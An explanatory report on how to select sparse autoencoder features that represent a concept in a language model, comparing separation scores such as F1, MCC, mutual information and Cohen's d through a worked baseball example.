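# How to choose the sparse autoencoder features that represent a concept

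## What does it mean for a sparse autoencoder feature to represent a concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activations of a larger one into parts that people can interpret. When a language model reads text, each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activation vector. A single entry rarely means much on its own. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries, so concepts lie on overlapping directions and each entry contributes to many of them. An SAE rewrites the vector as a much longer list in which most numbers are zero. Each position in the longer list is a feature, and when this works well, a feature is non-zero mainly for one recognisable thing. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025)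 mentions features for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script.

Features come without labels. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. These SAEs have between roughly 16,000 and a million features each and were trained without a list of concepts. Someone who wants the feature for baseball therefore needs a selection criterion, which is a score or rule for ranking or accepting features. Which criterion makes sense depends on what "represent" means, and the way an SAE works allows several meanings.

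### How an SAE computes its features

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation vector, with $n$ entries, and $M$ for the number of features, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The SAE has an encoder, which computes the features, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from them:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

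The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row $\mathbf{w}_i$ per feature, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ has one offset $b_i$ per feature. Together they give feature $i$ its pre-activation, $z_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$. The activation function $\sigma$ turns the pre-activations into feature values $f_i$ that are never negative and mostly zero. A feature fires when its value is above zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column $\mathbf{d}_i$ per feature, called its decoder direction, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector. The rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ plus the sum of all $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$, so each firing feature adds its own direction, scaled by its value. The same two equations define the SAEs in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

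Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. $S$ is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted against accuracy. Early SAEs used the L1 penalty, the sum of all the feature values, which also pushes the values of correctly firing features too low. Newer ones often penalise the number of firing features. The average of that number over many inputs is called L0, and in Gemma Scope 2 the target values range from 10 to 150. The loss has no term for matching concepts. A feature survives training because it helps to rebuild activations using few features, so it may not match anything people have a word for.

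The activation function settles which features fire. The simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, point out a weakness: the score tends to be high when a concept is present, but when the concept is absent it is low without always being negative. Suppose a baseball feature scores 2.0 on a sentence about a pitcher and 0.3 on a sentence about cricket. Under ReLU it fires on both. Lowering the offset by 0.4 removes the false alarm, but then the pitcher sentence gets 1.6 and the SAE understates how much baseball is there. Their alternative, JumpReLU, gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta_i$:

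$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5 the cricket sentence gets zero and the pitcher sentence keeps its full 2.0.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) introduced Top-K SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty. For each input, they keep the $K$ highest scores and set the rest to zero, along with any negative scores among the $K$. Whether a feature fires therefore depends on the other features' scores. A baseball feature that scores 2.0 can fire on one sentence but not on another where $K$ other features score higher. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that ranks scores across a whole batch of inputs, so more features fire on some inputs than on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, and the SAE works like a JumpReLU one.

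These rules also determine the shape of a feature's activation region, the set of inputs on which it fires. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Hindupur and colleagues show that with Top-K, it is a collection of wedges whose edges depend on the competing features.

### One vector to detect, another to add

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder row $\mathbf{w}_i$ determines when the feature fires, and the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ determines what the feature adds to the activation when it fires.

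A feature's encoder and decoder directions differ for a good reason: a vector that detects a signal well also has to cancel out whatever tends to accompany that signal. For example, the encoder row for baseball might put negative weight on something that cricket and rounders share. For this reason, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the decoder direction as the better indication of what a feature represents. Liu and Deng compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average is about 0.8 in SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. In SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, it is well below the Gemma values at every depth.

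A feature's decoder direction can match a concept even if the feature doesn't fire when the concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy model in which the concepts' true directions are known. The model compresses 32 artificial concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal then trained a Top-K SAE on it. For each of the 22, some decoder direction matched the concept's true direction with a cosine of at least 0.90. Yet for two of them, the matching feature never fired in 500 samples containing the concept, although both cosines were above 0.999. The toy model had placed two concepts at opposite ends of one line. The SAE learned a single decoder direction for that line, and its encoder fires only for one end.

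Bal's cosine measure is partly to blame because it ignores sign, as is common. A signed cosine would have exposed both cases. Still, when Bal forced the feature to a negative value, which its encoder can never produce, the missing concept's output rose by more than a hundred times the average change in the other outputs. In a real model, GPT-2 small, the same audit covered 83 concepts and found a close decoder match for seven. One of the matching features never fired for its concept, but seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens.

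A feature can also detect a concept without making the model more likely to write about it. Liu and Deng checked whether a feature's encoder row aligns with a coherent cluster of input words, and whether its decoder direction promotes a coherent cluster of output words. In the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many features pass the encoder check and almost none pass the decoder check. By the last layer, over half pass the decoder check and a negligible number pass the encoder check. An early feature that reliably detects the word "baseball" might not make the model more likely to write that word. It may well affect later layers, but looking at the output words it promotes can't show this.

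### Selecting a feature and describing one

This report explains how to start with a concept and choose the features that represent it. In much of the literature, researchers instead start with a feature and want a description of it, so they collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common.

The two tasks can give different answers, because the best available feature for a concept may not be about that concept. If an SAE has a single feature for all bat-and-ball games, that feature may be the best candidate for baseball, but an accurate description of it would be "bat-and-ball games", so searching the descriptions for "baseball" would miss it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give an example of three features that all fire on every tiger, one of which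 also fires on cars. The feature that also fires on cars belongs on the list of tiger features, but "tiger" is a poor description of it.

They also measured how often the two directions disagree. On artificial data with overlapping clusters, they selected a group of features for each cluster and then checked which cluster the group matched best. When the region where a cluster's shared features all fire contained another whole cluster, the best match was a different cluster 83% of the time with ReLU and 80% with Top-K. For clusters that sat inside another's region but contained no other cluster in their own, the figures were 2.5% and 4.8%. Features selected for broad concepts are the most likely to match a different concept better.

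Zhang and colleagues tested 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on spelling concepts, such as "the token begins with b". For each concept, they picked the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. Only 0.3% of concepts were also the best description of the feature picked for them. The feature for b, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so "a b near the start" would describe it more accurately. The 0.3% figure comes from one selection rule and a difficult set of concepts. Tokens that begin with "st" also begin with "s", so the two concepts compete for the same features. The result would probably be better for a topic like baseball. Even so, a feature's published description is weak evidence about which concept it would be the best choice for.

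### What counts as the concept

A criterion compares features with something that stands in for the concept, and researchers use quite different stand-ins.

The most common way to specify a concept is with a labelled set of examples. Jørgensen and Hansen use posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. Posts tagged "baseball" are the positive examples, meaning inputs labelled as containing the concept, and posts without the tag are the negative examples. The concept therefore depends on how users tagged their posts. If someone asks about home runs but uses only the tag "mlb", the post counts as negative, and a feature that fires on it gets a lower score. Zhang and colleagues go further and define a concept as a set of inputs.

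A concept can also be a direction in activation space. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes each concept along its own direction and adds the directions together. To find a concept's direction, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Its weights form a vector, so researchers can look for the decoder direction closest to it. A feature's encoder has the same form as a linear probe, and Jørgensen and Hansen regard an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. Because a probe's weights, like an encoder row, are tuned for detection, the SAE may represent the concept even if no decoder direction closely matches them.

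Some concepts have a range of values that no single direction captures. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the days of the week in a ring and colours on a curved bowl, with hue varying around the bowl. It may be most natural to represent such a concept with several features that each cover part of the shape.

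Finally, the concept may be something the model does. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study copying, among other behaviours, in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They give the model a string of random words, repeat part of it later, and keep the cases where the model correctly continues with the word that came next the first time. The words change from prompt to prompt and only the operation stays the same, so there is no topic for a feature to fire on and no fixed word for it to promote.

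### Four questions to ask of a baseball feature

Take baseball again, and a feature that someone proposes for it. Existing criteria ask one or more of these questions:

- Does the feature fire on baseball and on nothing else? A criterion of this kind compares its firing on positive examples with its firing on negative ones, such as posts about cricket or cooking.
- Does its activation region fit the region of baseball closely? A feature can sort every post in a dataset correctly and still cover a large empty area around the baseball posts, where some future text about softball might land.
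- Does its decoder direction rebuild the activations that baseball produces? Here one scales the direction, alone or together with those of a few other features, and checks how near the result comes to the model's actual activation on baseball text.
- Does changing the feature change what the model writes? If someone turns it up while the model is composing a poem, the poem should turn to baseball without falling apart.

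These are called separation, approximation, reconstruction and steering. Detection, a weaker form of separation, requires only that the feature fire on all the baseball examples, even if it also fires on other examples.

Steering means changing a feature's value while the model runs. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen use, one sets feature $i$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decodes, and adds back the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the SAE had failed to rebuild. Because the decoder only adds up directions, everything else cancels and the new activation is

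$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the feature's contribution, which researchers call ablation. The encoder affects this formula only through the current value $f_i(\mathbf{x})$. This value is zero on text where the feature is not firing, so steering there tests the decoder direction and the rest of the model, but does not test whether the feature detects baseball.

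Whatever a criterion measures, the features it selects need checking on held-out data, meaning examples that weren't used to select them. With so many candidates, some will look good by luck. If an SAE had 65,536 features that each fired at random with probability 1/2 on each example, and the test had five positive and five negative examples, each feature would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. About 64 of them would then look like perfect baseball features.

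The settings of a criterion can overfit in the same way. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned theirs on layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B with seven forums, including the sports forum, and held out layer 17 and four other forums. For baseball, only the layer 17 results test the settings on anything new, and they test them on a new layer but not a new forum.

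## Which scores measure how well a feature separates a concept from everything else?

Real features don't separate concepts perfectly. A baseball feature, for example, fails to fire on some baseball texts and fires on some texts about other things. A separation score combines both kinds of error into one number, which can be used to rank thousands of features. Researchers use about ten such scores, which differ mainly in how much weight they give each kind of error. This difference is enough to change which features rank highest.

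Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts, 50 of them about baseball, and three features look promising:

| Feature | Fires on positives (of 50) | Fires on negatives (of 950) | Recall $t$ | False-alarm rate $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| B | 48 | 190 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| C | 35 | 19 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

A might be a feature for one baseball club. It never fires on negatives but misses most positives. B might be a feature for sport in general. C is a decent baseball feature that misses some positives and fires on some negatives. Recall $t$ is the share of positives on which a feature fires, the false-alarm rate $u$ is the share of negatives on which it fires, and $\pi$ is the share of positives in the dataset, here 0.05. TP and FP are the numbers of positives and negatives on which the feature fires, and FN and TN are the numbers of positives and negatives on which it does not.

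### Scores that use only firing and silence

Precision is the share of a feature's firings that are on texts about the concept, $TP/(TP+FP)$. A has a precision of 1.00, C of 0.65 and B of 0.20. The formula doesn't include the 35 baseball texts that A misses, so precision alone favours narrow features.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, use a close relative of precision. They had language models grade news summaries and looked for features that fire mostly on summaries that experts rated highly, or mostly on summaries that experts rated poorly. For each feature they take the share $p$ of its firings that fall on good summaries and compare it with the share $\pi$ of good summaries in the data, using an effect size called Cohen's $h$:

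$$h = 2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{p} - \arcsin\sqrt{\pi}\right)$$

The arcsine gives more weight to gaps between shares near 0 or 1, where estimates vary less than they do near one half. The method keeps features with $h$ above 0.2 or below −0.2. In the baseball example, A scores 2.69, C 1.42 and B 0.48, so all three would pass, and ranking them by $h$ gives the same order as ranking them by precision.

The difference in firing frequency, $t - u$, accounts for misses. It is 0.30 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.68 for C. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find features that fire on names the model can give correct facts about but not on names it can't, or the reverse.

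*SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a paired version to find features that respond to an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. It runs 800 texts with and without the instruction and scores each feature by the share of texts on which adding the instruction switches it on. Unlike the plain difference, this score doesn't subtract the texts on which the instruction switches the feature off. A feature that switches on in 40% of pairs and off in another 40% would score 0.40, even though it fires equally often with and without the instruction.

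AUROC is the chance that a random positive gets a higher activation than a random negative, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(f_+ > f_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(f_+ = f_-)$$

$f_+$ and $f_-$ are the feature's values on the two random examples. If we record only whether the feature fires, AUROC equals $(1 + t - u)/2$, so it ranks features exactly as the frequency difference does. It is 0.65 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.84 for C. With the actual activation values, B's AUROC could be as low as 0.78, if all its false alarms are stronger than its correct firings, or as high as 0.98, if they are all weaker. C has so few false alarms that its AUROC stays between 0.83 and 0.85. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) applies an existing method called AURA to SAE features. To remove a concept, AURA dampens every feature whose AUROC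 for that concept exceeds 0.5, the value a random feature would get.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Jørgensen and Hansen chose F1 because they expect a feature with high recall and low precision to represent a broader category than the label, and a feature with high precision and low recall to represent a narrower category. Feature C has the highest F1 at 0.67, followed by A at 0.46 and B at 0.33.

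The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here firing and the label. It is 1 when they always match, 0 when they have nothing to do with each other and −1 when they never match:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

C again scores highest, at 0.66, followed by A at 0.54 and B at 0.39. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of locating concepts such as animals or countries in a model's activations. For SAEs, it ranks features by their MCC with a label for whether the concept is present, and keeps the top $k$.

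Mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the label disappears once one knows whether the feature fired. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no variable with probability $p$ is its entropy, $H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. With $q = \pi t + (1-\pi)u$ for the feature's overall firing rate, the mutual information is

$$I = H_b(q) - \pi H_b(t) - (1-\pi)H_b(u)$$

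Knowing whether a random text is about baseball is worth 0.29 bits. C supplies 0.12 of them, B 0.09 and A 0.07.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, introduced SpARE, which selects features by their mutual information with a label. They give a model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training and label each case by whether the model answers from the passage or from memory. Mutual information has no sign, so a feature that fires only on negatives can score as high as one that fires only on positives. They therefore compare each selected feature's mean activation under the two behaviours to see which one it goes with.

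The score is also computed for each feature separately, so two features that carry the same information can both rank highly. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) uses SpARE's selection rule and reports that good steering can require more than 50 features in one layer, many of them redundant.

### Why the best feature changes with the class balance

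Now suppose the dataset has 500 baseball texts and 500 others, and each feature keeps its recall and its false-alarm rate. Nothing about the features has changed, yet several scores now put a different one first:

| Score | A (50 / 950) | B (50 / 950) | C (50 / 950) | A (500 / 500) | B (500 / 500) | C (500 / 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
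| Frequency difference | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| AUROC, firing only | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| MCC | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Mutual information, bits | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The reason is easiest to see if one writes F1 in terms of rates:

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{1 + t + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,u}$$

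The factor in front of $u$ is the number of negatives per positive. In the first dataset it is 19, so B's false-alarm rate of 0.20 adds 3.8 to the denominator. In the balanced dataset the same rate adds only 0.2, and B's better recall puts it ahead of C. B and C tie when about 32% of the texts are positive. MCC and mutual information also depend on $\pi$, and their rankings of B and C reverse in the same way. The frequency difference and AUROC don't depend on $\pi$, so they put B first in both datasets.

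Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, removes the dependence from mutual information by giving both classes a weight of one half, whatever their sizes. The result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two firing distributions:

$$j = H_b\!\left(\tfrac{t+u}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H_b(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}H_b(u)$$

The balanced columns of the table give its values for the three features, so B ranks first. Morise sums $j$ over all features to measure how far apart two datasets are, and designs steering vectors that reduce this distance.

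Ignoring the class balance doesn't necessarily make a score fairer. If one text in a thousand is about baseball, fewer than one in 200 of B's firings will be on baseball texts. B would therefore be useless for finding them in a large collection, even though it has the best AUROC.

Jørgensen and Hansen ran into the class balance because they match features to Stack Exchange tags, some of which are much commoner than others. An F1 of 0.5 for a rare tag means something different from an F1 of 0.5 for a common one. Their solution is a calibrated F1, an existing measure that replaces the dataset's share of positives with a fixed reference share $\pi_0$:

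$$F_1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP_\tau}{2\,TP_\tau + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP_\tau + FN_\tau}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the share of a text's tokens on which a feature must fire before the text counts as a hit. Values from 0.05 to 0.95 are tried, and the best one is kept for each pair of feature and tag. If $\pi_0$ equals $\pi$, the weight on false positives is 1 and the formula gives ordinary F1.

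Calibration makes tags comparable, but someone still has to choose $\pi_0$. Of the three baseball features, B ranks first if $\pi_0$ is above 0.32, C if it is between about 0.015 and 0.32, and A if it is below about 0.015. Jørgensen and Hansen chose 0.001, which gives A a score of 0.46, C 0.06 and B 0.01.

Jørgensen and Hansen offer a hypothesis for why such a low $\pi_0$ works. Some posts lack tags for topics they mention. For example, a post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe in passing without having a tag for it. A heavy penalty on false alarms may help despite the missing tags, because it raises the best threshold $\tau$. With a high threshold, only posts that discuss Europe at length count as hits, and those are the most likely to have the tag. In a simulation with two overlapping bell curves, a low $\pi_0$ did favour high thresholds and well-separated curves.

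A low $\pi_0$ also makes the score very sensitive to individual false alarms. At 0.001, each false alarm in the baseball dataset weighs as much as 53 missed baseball texts. If A fired on just one of the 950 negatives, its score would drop from 0.46 to 0.26. A value this low therefore requires a very large set of negatives. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned 0.001 by hand, checking how well the selected features steered, so it may not suit labels that are more complete than user tags.

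### Scores that use the strength of the activation

All the scores so far can be computed just from whether the feature fires, although some also accept activation values. The simplest score that needs those values is the difference in mean activation, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the feature's average activations over positives and negatives. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) call it Diffmean and test it alongside other scores in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*.

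This score tends to be higher for features with large values, and features differ a lot in scale. In plots that Fereidouni and colleagues made from news articles, one feature ranges from about 400 to 560 and another in the same SAE from about 15 to 45. A difference of 20 would be small for the first feature and large for the second.

Cohen's $d$ corrects for scale by dividing by the standard deviation, pooled over both classes:

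$$d = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \frac{(n_+ - 1)s_+^2 + (n_- - 1)s_-^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ the standard deviations within each class. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use a variant to find features that fire on unsafe text:

$$s = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{s_+ + s_-}$$

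Dividing the mean difference by the spread also limits the effect of outliers. SAE features occasionally take extreme values, and a few of these can produce a large mean difference in a feature that is otherwise inactive.

The variant is half of $d$ when both classes have the same spread, but the two formulas can rank features differently when the spreads differ. With firing scored as 1 and silence as 0, $d$ is 3.98 for C, 2.92 for A and 1.94 for B, whereas the variant is 1.28 for B, 1.14 for C and 0.65 for A. The rankings differ because the pooled deviation in $d$ depends mostly on the 950 negatives, on which A and C hardly vary, while the variant weights both classes equally. In the balanced dataset, $d$ is also highest for B.

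Pearson correlation, the usual measure of a linear relationship, applies to labels and to outcomes that come in degrees:

$$r = \frac{\text{Cov}(f, y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(f)\,\text{Var}(y)}}$$

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) takes $y$ to be the model's success at a task, such as answering a question correctly or refusing a harmful request. A feature scores highly if it is more active when the model succeeds. *CorrSteer* keeps only positive correlations and then tests the selected features by steering, because a feature can accompany success without contributing to it.

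When $y$ is a yes-or-no label, correlation and Cohen's $d$ rank features in the same order, because in a large dataset $r = d/\sqrt{d^2 + 1/(\pi(1-\pi))}$, which always rises with $d$. If the activation is also reduced to firing or not firing, $r$ is the MCC. Ranking first by all three scores therefore counts as only one piece of evidence for a feature.

Means and correlations can't detect every kind of difference. A feature might have a value near 5 on baseball texts, near 2 on half of the other texts and near 8 on the rest. The means are equal, the correlation is zero and AUROC is 0.5, yet the value separates the classes perfectly. Mutual information on the full activation values would detect this difference. Zhao and colleagues estimate it with a method that compares each example with its nearest neighbours.

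Fereidouni and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance for the same reason. For two classes it is

$$D_{JS} = \sqrt{H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P_+) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P_-)}$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of the feature's values on positives and negatives, $M$ is their average and $H$ is entropy in bits. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For $k$ concepts, they average over all $k$ distributions and divide by $\sqrt{\log_2 k}$.

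Fereidouni and colleagues use the distance to compare SAEs with the neurons of the original model. On news articles in four categories, the average distance was 0.37 for neurons in Gemma-2-2B, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. The distance could also rank features, but it has two drawbacks. First, any feature whose activations all belong to one concept is assigned a distance of 1. If zeros don't count as activations, feature A would get a perfect score despite not activating on 70% of the baseball texts. Second, a feature like the one with values near 2, 5 and 8 can score well but is hard to use, because no single threshold picks out baseball and turning the feature up moves it away from its baseball value.

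### From tokens to texts

An SAE gives every token its own feature values, but a label usually covers a whole text, so each feature's token values have to be combined into one score per text before any of these formulas apply. Suppose that in a baseball post of 200 tokens, one feature has the value 8 on two tokens and 0 on the rest, while another has the value 0.5 on 100 tokens and 0 on the rest. The first feature scores higher by maximum (8 versus 0.5), but the second scores higher by mean (0.25 versus 0.08) and by the share of tokens on which it fires (0.50 versus 0.01).

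Fang and colleagues use a feature's maximum activation in a text because a single phrase can make the text unsafe. However, longer texts give the feature more chances to fire by mistake. A feature that does so on one token in a thousand will fire at least once in 18% of 200-token texts and 86% of 2,000-token texts.

Jørgensen and Hansen use the share of a post's tokens on which a feature fires, which suits a topic that runs through the post. At their lowest threshold, 0.05, a feature has to fire on more than ten tokens of a 200-token post to count. A feature that fires only on the word "baseball" would usually fall below that threshold, however reliable it is.

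Mean pooling did worse than maximum pooling in a comparison on the project page of *CorrSteer* (2025). Without steering, Gemma-2-2B refused about 47% of harmful requests. Steering with maximum pooling raised that rate, while steering with mean pooling lowered it to 0%. The page attributes the drop to averaging, which dilutes a feature that fires on few tokens. But the method uses the pooled values both to select features and to set the steering strength, so the drop doesn't show that the mean selected the wrong features.

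Another option is to read the features at only one position. Ferrando and colleagues use the last token of a name, because a language model processes text from left to right and the whole name isn't available until that token. Zhao and colleagues, and Haldar and colleagues, use the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. This makes sense for a decision the model is about to make, but less so for a topic, since the last token of a baseball post may be a full stop at which no baseball feature fires.

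When the aim is to change what a model writes, features can also be selected using either the tokens it reads or the tokens it produces. Cho and colleagues use generated tokens, arguing that features active on the prompt reflect how the model processes its input, while steering targets its output. They also moved three competing methods, including SpARE, from prompt tokens to generated ones while keeping each method's own criterion, and report that all three improved. The argument doesn't apply to detecting baseball in existing texts, because there is no output.

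The threshold for counting a feature as firing can be set above zero. Suppose most of B's false positives are weak activations, and a higher threshold removes 180 of the 190 but also loses 8 correct firings. B then has 40 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 misses, and its F1 rises from 0.33 to 0.80, well above C's. Ranking features by F1 without trying different thresholds can therefore discard the best candidate. Like any other setting, the chosen threshold needs checking on held-out data.

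### How many examples a score needs

An estimated recall of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06 with 50 positives and 0.14 with 10. Even in the baseball example, B's lead over C in frequency difference (0.76 against 0.68) is only about as large as its standard error, so a new sample of texts could easily reverse it.

Jørgensen and Hansen leave out any tag with fewer than 50 posts. In their simulations, the calibrated F1 varied widely with fewer than about 40 positives, partly because the number of hits could take only a few values. Zhao and colleagues found that steering improved as they increased the number of examples used to estimate mutual information from 8 to 128, but hardly improved after that. *CorrSteer*'s performance levels off at about 4,000 examples, according to its project page. The last two numbers come from different tasks and measure steering success, so they are rough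 guides to how many examples a ranking needs.

At the 5% level, an ordinary significance test would still pass, by luck, up to about 820 of 16,384 features that have nothing to do with baseball. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a limit of about 3 in a million. A feature that fires on four of the 50 baseball texts and nothing else has perfect precision, but it fails the corrected test because four random firings would all land on baseball texts with a probability of 5.6 in a million. Five such firings would be enough to pass.

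Haldar and colleagues require features to pass Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a feature's firing would be split this unevenly between two groups if it were unrelated to quality. They use the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. This matters less here because only 132 to 152 features ever fired in the setting they used for Gemma 3. Chance would account for about eight of those at most, whereas they selected between 42 and 87 for each quality criterion. The test also treats summaries as independent, which may be a bigger problem because their 1,600 summaries cover only 100 articles.

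Another check is to shuffle the labels and select features again. The project page of *CorrSteer* reports this test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy was 52% without steering, 55% when steering with features selected on the real labels, and 6% with features selected on shuffled labels. The gain therefore depends on selecting features with the real labels.

### Separation in every domain

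A single score over a mixed dataset can hide the fact that a feature works on only part of the data. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about an entity, regardless of the entity's type. They used basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and excluded the rest.

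For each feature $j$ and entity type $e$, they computed the difference in firing frequency $s_j^e$ between known and unknown names. They then chose the feature whose lowest difference across the four types was highest:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \; \min_e \; s_j^e$$

Suppose one feature has a difference of 0.95 for players, 0.90 for films and 0.90 for cities, but only 0.10 for songs. Another has differences of 0.65, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60. The first has the higher average, 0.71 against 0.64, but the worst-case rule picks the second because its lowest difference is 0.60 rather than 0.10. Ferrando and colleagues used this rule to search all layers, after removing features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection. They ran the same procedure with the signs reversed to find a feature for unknown entities.

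The features that did best by this rule were in the middle layers of both the Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A further check used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown entities fired more often on these titles, and the features for known entities fired less often.

The rule suits a concept that should be the same in every domain. Its result depends heavily on the domain with the fewest examples, because a score that is low by chance in one domain is enough to reject a feature. The rule also assumes that a single feature covers all the domains. If the SAE has two excellent features, one for known players and one for known songs, the rule would reject both and choose a mediocre general one.

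### When the choice of score matters

Fang and colleagues compared their standardised difference with F1, Pearson correlation and mutual information, and found the feature rankings highly consistent, though they give no figure for the agreement. They also plotted features by precision and recall for four kinds of unsafe content, and features with high standardised differences tended to have high precision and recall.

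This is consistent with the baseball example. If one feature has both a higher recall and a lower false-alarm rate than another, it scores higher on precision, frequency difference, F1, MCC and mutual information at any class balance, as long as both features fire more often on positives than on negatives. The scores rank A, B and C differently because none of the three is best on both recall and false-alarm rate. Fang and colleagues worked with a model that its developers had trained to recognise unsafe content, so some of its features probably beat the rest on both. A roughly balanced dataset also makes the rankings more similar. In the 500/500 columns, every score except precision ranks B first. Fang and colleagues also typically keep 32 features, so a swap between first and second place doesn't change which ones they select.

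Neither condition is likely to hold for baseball in a realistic collection, because positives are rare and the candidates tend to be a mix of narrow, broad and leaky features. So it makes sense to look at recall and the false-alarm rate separately before trusting any score that combines them.

Steering experiments have produced mixed results on how much the choice of score matters. Cho and colleagues conclude that selecting features by correlation works better than selecting them by mutual information, but most of the differences in their comparison are within the noise. On MMLU with Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 55.5% with correlation and 55.0% with mutual information, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9 points across repeated runs. On a test of social bias with ambiguous questions, mutual information did better, with 64.8% against 62.1%.

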